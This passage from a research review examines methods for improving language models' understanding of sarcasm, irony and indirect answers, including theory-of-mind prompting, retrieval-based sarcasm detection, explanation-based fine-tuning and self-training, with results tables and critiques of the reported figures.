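| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2 / 86.2 | 82.9 / 83.6 | 84.9 / 86.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.5 / 92.9 | 93.3 / 92.2 | 91.8 / 91.5 |

The theory-of-mind questions raised the two Llama models' scores by four to seven points but lowered Gemini's by about one and a half. With plain instructions, Gemini had made only six errors in 375 answers on the written English tasks that have labelled wrong options, so extra reasoning there could do little except introduce mistakes. Its drop is small, equivalent to about three or four items across tasks of twenty items each.

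The wording of the theory-of-mind questions mattered about as much as using them. Across all models and both languages, plain instructions scored about 65%. Two versions of the questions scored 66.8%, and the version that explicitly contrasted the speaker's mind with the literal meaning scored 68.5%.

The theory-of-mind questions lowered the share of errors that were literal, and chain-of-thought slightly raised it. But that share can fall either because there are fewer literal errors or because there are more errors of other kinds. Multiplying each share by the error rate gives a rough count of literal errors per 100 answers.

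| | Literal errors, plain | Literal errors, theory of mind | Other errors, plain | Other errors, theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written items, English | 20.9 | 17.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Written items, Chinese | 20.6 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Television, English | 26.4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Television, Chinese | 24.5 | 21.4 | 27.6 | 24.9 |

With the questions, models made about three fewer literal errors per 100 answers on the written items, but about one more error of another kind. On television dialogue, they made fewer errors of both kinds. The questions therefore mostly worked as intended, and only a small part of the drop in literal errors on written items came from replacing one wrong reading with another.

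Chain-of-thought helped most with brief indirect replies such as "I'm more of a night owl", where accuracy rose by 5.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese. These replies need a single connecting fact, which a written reasoning step can supply. On English television dialogue, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

#### Stating the theory

Sato and colleagues brought GPT-4o up to the human level on irony by giving it a summary of Grice's theory. They compared this with giving it a summary of Wilson and Sperber's relevance theory, or only the name of a theory. According to relevance theory, listeners look for an interpretation whose effects on their thinking are worth the effort of reaching it. After reviewers asked whether any impressive-sounding theory would do, the researchers added unrelated theories and invented ones, such as "Distance-Primacy" theory, in which a remark made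 within 50 centimetres of the listener is always a command.

| Accuracy on five tasks | GPT-4o | phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 87.7% | 77.5% | 59.2% |
| Summary of Grice's theory | 94.0% | 87.7% | 65.6% |
| Summary of relevance theory | 93.5% | 86.7% | 60.4% |
| Name of Grice's theory only | 90.2% | 79.6% | 63.5% |
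| Name of the invented theory only | 90.0% | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Description of the invented theory | 86.9% | 67.8% | 55.4% |

On GPT-4o, naming the invented theory helped as much as naming Grice's, so the gain from a name alone is not evidence that the model recalled any linguistics. The full summaries did better than every control, so their content matters.

The gain from adding a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt depends on whether the baseline is an immediate answer or chain-of-thought. On irony, GPT-4o scored 69% when it answered immediately, 86% with chain-of-thought and 92% with the summary, so most of its gain came from having room to reason. Phi-4 scored 74%, 67% and 90% under the same conditions, so its gain came from the summary.

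The summary of Grice's theory raised small models' scores on irony but lowered them on deceit. Llama 3.1 8B went from 47% to 70% on irony and from 77% to 66% on deceit, and Qwen2.5 7B went from 40% to 55% on irony and from 82% to 72% on deceit. Under the summary's instructions, the model should look for a further meaning behind any mismatch with the maxims, which suits irony but not a lie like Henry's to his mother. GPT-4o stayed at 97% on deceit and phi-4 improved, so the larger models could apply the theory without this confusion.

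These percentages also come from few stories. The 520 questions appear to be 104 stories, each asked five times with the answer options in a different order, so the fall from 77% to 66% on deceit amounts to about two stories out of 20.

### Adding background and examples

Better reasoning doesn't help when the model lacks a fact. Iskandardinata and colleagues (2025) therefore extended pragmatic metacognitive prompting with background knowledge for each text. They got this knowledge either from a web search or by asking the model to write down what it knew before judging the text.

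A search can supply only some of the missing context, such as facts about driving in Detroit. It can't supply what a stranger's "nice friend" did unless the writer described it somewhere public.

Zhou and colleagues' system, RAM-SD, retrieves something else, namely labelled posts that resemble the one in question. It works in four stages, and GPT-4o carries out all the reasoning:

1. The system finds the three most similar sarcastic posts and the three most similar sincere ones in the training data. GPT-4o writes a short explanation of why each has its label.
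2. GPT-4o guesses the situation behind the new post and picks one of three plans. One is for remarks that clash with expectations, another for remarks that need outside knowledge and the last for simple, obvious irony.
3. Depending on the plan, GPT-4o analyses the post under several separate instructions, for example to describe the literal meaning, find exaggeration or identify people and events.
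4. GPT-4o combines these analyses into a probability of sarcasm and an explanation.

RAM-SD's average macro-F1 was 77.74. Zhou and colleagues emphasise its 7.01-point lead over GPT-4o with the chain of contradiction, but it led the best competitor, CAF-I, by only 1.4 points. CAF-I, which uses several cooperating instructions, averaged 76.31 and did better on the television lines, scoring 74.73 to RAM-SD's 69.32.

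To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed parts one at a time.

| Part removed | Average macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.74 | |
| Choice of plan | 74.47 | −3.27 |
| Check for clashes | 74.65 | −3.09 |
| Retrieved examples | 75.05 | −2.69 |
| Check for exaggeration and similar devices | 75.17 | −2.57 |
| Check for outside knowledge | 75.31 | −2.43 |

Removing any one part lowered the score by about three points. The differences between the parts are too small to rank them, because each score has a margin of about one point. The system without retrieval still beat plain GPT-4o by more than seven points, so most of the gain came from the division into stages.

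The retrieved examples added 6.2 points on the tweets, 3.2 and 1.4 on the two sets of debate posts, and nothing on the television lines. Similar posts with labels show the model how people in that collection label sarcasm, much as fine-tuning does, so the comparison with models that saw no labelled examples is uneven. These posts give little information about what happened before the remark being judged.

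Zhou and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 87.10 and an accuracy of 86.30 for the tweets, but with two labels, macro-F1 as usually defined can't exceed accuracy. Either one figure is wrong or they calculated macro-F1 another way.

Retrieval didn't remove the tendency to mistake sincere remarks for sarcasm. RAM-SD was 86.30% accurate on the 784 tweets, so it misjudged about 107 of them. False alarms made up 97.4% of these errors, which means it misjudged about 104 sincere tweets and missed only about three sarcastic ones. One false alarm was a sincere remark to an account that refers to itself in the plural. The system retrieved tweets that mocked other accounts, apparently because they also mentioned users by name. This mistake affected every later stage, as GPT-4o inferred "indirect mockery", found weak signs of irony under the separate instructions and gave an 85% probability of sarcasm.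 On the larger set of debate posts and on the television lines, most errors were missed sarcasm, so a single correction for the bias wouldn't suit all four collections.

### Scoring the parts of irony separately

Inoshita and Mizuno's system, WM-SAR, turns the separate steps into numbers. GPT-4.1-mini first rates the literal meaning of the post from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), ignoring the context. It then imagines a plausible situation, consisting of who is speaking to whom, where, and what has just happened, and rates how people would normally judge that situation on the same scale. The system calculates

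D = literal rating − expected rating

and records whether the two ratings have opposite signs. GPT-4.1-mini also rates from 0 to 1 how well the post fits a sarcastic intention. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs its inputs to give a probability, combines these numbers after training on labelled posts.

Cynthia's "superb" after the bad premiere would get a high literal rating and a low expected one, so D would be large. WM-SAR includes an intention score for cases that such a clash alone would misjudge. Removing the intention score reduced performance much more than removing D or the comparison of signs.

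That result is weaker evidence for splitting the task than it seems, because rating how well a post fits a sarcastic intention is close to judging directly whether it is sarcastic. The largest weights in the regression all belong to versions of this rating, so much of the final decision may be the model's ordinary answer expressed as a number.

WM-SAR averaged a macro-F1 of 0.750, against 0.730 for GPT-4.1-mini with a plain instruction. Its lead was also two points on the smaller set of debate posts, which is about four of the roughly 200 test posts. WM-SAR's regression and cut-off were also fitted to labelled data from each collection, while GPT-4.1-mini's threshold for answering "sarcastic" was not tuned. A fairer control would fit a cut-off to GPT-4.1-mini's own probabilities. WM-SAR took 7.7 seconds per post, compared with 0.9 for GPT-4.1-mini.

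The system's intermediate ratings can show where a mistake arose. It misjudged the sarcastic post "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." GPT-4.1-mini gave the words a literal rating of 0.8, then imagined a situation in which praise was appropriate and rated that 0.8 too. D was therefore 0, and the intention score was only 0.1. The model had no information about the publication except the remark, so it imagined a situation that agreed with the remark. Breaking up the task can help a model use the facts it has, but it doesn't supply missing context.

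Comparisons between such systems are also unreliable because the same system can score very differently in different studies. CAF-I averaged 76.8 on the debate posts and tweets in Zhou and colleagues' tests but 64.3 in Inoshita and Mizuno's, which used a different language model. The change of language model can't explain the results of SAWS, an older neural network that the researchers train themselves, which scored 70.2 in one study and 55.8 in the other. These gaps between the two setups are much larger than the gains that either team reports for its own system.

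### Training on explanations

A prompt has to be repeated in every conversation, whereas training changes the model itself. SarcasmReasoner did this for speech by training a model on explanations of what its clips contain. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, did something similar for indirect answers in text, where the model has to decide whether a reply means yes or no. They call the written explanations "thoughts" and made the training examples as follows:

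1. They took questions and indirect answers that people had already labelled, and had GPT-4o-mini write more indirect answers to the same questions. This gave about 66,000 examples.
2. GPT-4o-mini received each question, answer and correct label, and explained how the answer leads to the label.
3. For comparison they needed plausible wrong explanations. Given the wrong label, GPT-4o-mini usually argued for the right one anyway, so a linguist wrote 50 templates that imitate misunderstandings.

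If a woman is asked whether she can bake a cake and replies "Can birds fly?", the good explanation is that the answer to her question is obviously yes, so she can bake one. A bad explanation might be that her reply is irrelevant.

The researchers trained three small models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the good explanation and the label. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of a good and a bad response, with the loss

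−log σ(β × [ψ(good) − ψ(bad)])

where ψ is the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become than in the original model, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Take β as 1. At the start both ψ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good response and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22.

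| Average macro-F1 on indirect answers | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning on labels | 44.8 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuning on explanations and labels | 82.3 | 78.4 | 93.3 |
| Preference training on labels | 67.9 | 80.8 | 88.5 |
| Preference training on explanations and labels | 81.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.12 points over training on labels alone. Llama's first result inflates this average, because fine-tuning on labels had made the model worse. Explanations helped Gemma in fine-tuning but hurt it in preference training. In the best result, Gemma with 2 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had no such training (93.1). But GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in two of the three test sets, as well as much of the training data. On the third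 test set, which has answers written by people, Gemma scored 90.9 and Llama scored 94.1.

#### Do the gains carry over?

The researchers tested Gemma on tasks it hadn't been trained on to see whether the training helped with other kinds of implied meaning. The table gives macro-F1 for the fine-tuned versions.

| | Before training | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an expression refers to | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 |
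| What a sentence takes for granted | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| Indirect answers from another collection | 61.4 | 59.7 | 76.4 |
| Sentence pairs on implicature and related inferences | 39.2 | 44.3 | 46.7 |
| Figurative sentence pairs (FLUTE) | 75.7 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
| Opposed metaphors (Fig-QA) | 62.1 | 58.4 | 63.7 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report an average transfer gain of 16.10 points over models trained on labels. Compared with the untrained Gemma, training on explanations added less than two points on either figurative test, and the model still misread sarcasm, metaphor and exaggeration. The gain on reference was large, but the untrained model scored so low that it may have misunderstood the task or the answer format. The indirect-answer test wasn't entirely new to the model, because some of its training examples used questions from the same collection, with answers written by GPT-4o-mini.

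Learning to explain indirect answers therefore helped mainly on other tasks where the untrained model had done very badly. An independent test supports this. Park, Huang and colleagues (*PRAGREST*, 2026) applied this training to Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning by default. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on indirect answers but fell from 73.4% to 69.8% on PragMega, a drop of about six questions.

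#### A model that writes its own lessons

Park and colleagues wanted to avoid both human labels and a stronger model as teacher, so in their method one model writes the exercises, solves them and marks the answers. With Qwen3-14B, the process went like this:

1. The model made up 1,000 everyday topics, such as planning healthy meals. For a topic and a category of pragmatics, such as implicature or metaphor, it wrote a situation, a question and an answer. This produced 6,000 usable exercises.
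2. The same model judged whether each exercise was clear and really needed pragmatic inference. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" and discarded the lower half.
3. The model solved the remaining 3,000 exercises with an extra instruction to compare the speaker's words with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. It then judged its own answers, and 2,816 passed.
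4. The researchers removed the extra instruction and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it would make the comparison without a reminder.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answered each exercise several times. Training made answers more likely if they scored better than the others in their group, with the model again as judge.

The comparison in the third step leads a listener from "some" to "not all". Ordinary step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily include that comparison, and it often led models to discard the inference.

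The training raised scores on three tests with right and wrong answers by an average of 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Qwen3-14B. The larger model came within one point of the available human scores on all three. It gained 4.1 points on PragMega, 3.8 on indirect answers and about 8.5 (calculated from the average) on metonymy, in which a speaker refers to something by naming a thing associated with it. Metonymy isn't one of the six categories in the exercises, so some of the benefit probably extended beyond those categories. The training didn't substantially lower scores on mathematics or general knowledge.

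The comparison with alternatives accounted for only part of the gain. Park and colleagues repeated the whole process with a general instruction to reason pragmatically. The PragMega scores are consistent with a test of 169 questions, so they can be converted into numbers of correct answers.

| Correct answers on PragMega (of 169) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 124 | 138 |
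| Self-training with general instruction | 131 | 143 |
| Self-training with comparison of alternatives | 136 | 145 |

With the comparison, the smaller model answered five more questions correctly and the larger one two more, both within the margin of error on a test this size. Practice on exercises about implied meaning seems to have helped at least as much.

A model that regularly misreads one kind of remark can write a training exercise with the wrong answer, give that answer and mark it correct. Human labels don't carry this risk. In a check of 100 of the model's verdicts on answers, 80 matched human judgments. Training on generated sarcasm can also teach a model shortcuts that fail on human writing, though here the model improved on tests it hadn't written.

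Park and colleagues analyzed the remaining mistakes and found that the training mainly reduced literal readings and missed intentions. The training could also have made the models quicker to expect a hidden meaning, but PragMega can't detect that. Testing the models on Guo and colleagues' opera stories would show whether the training made them better at telling irony from sincere praise and from lies.
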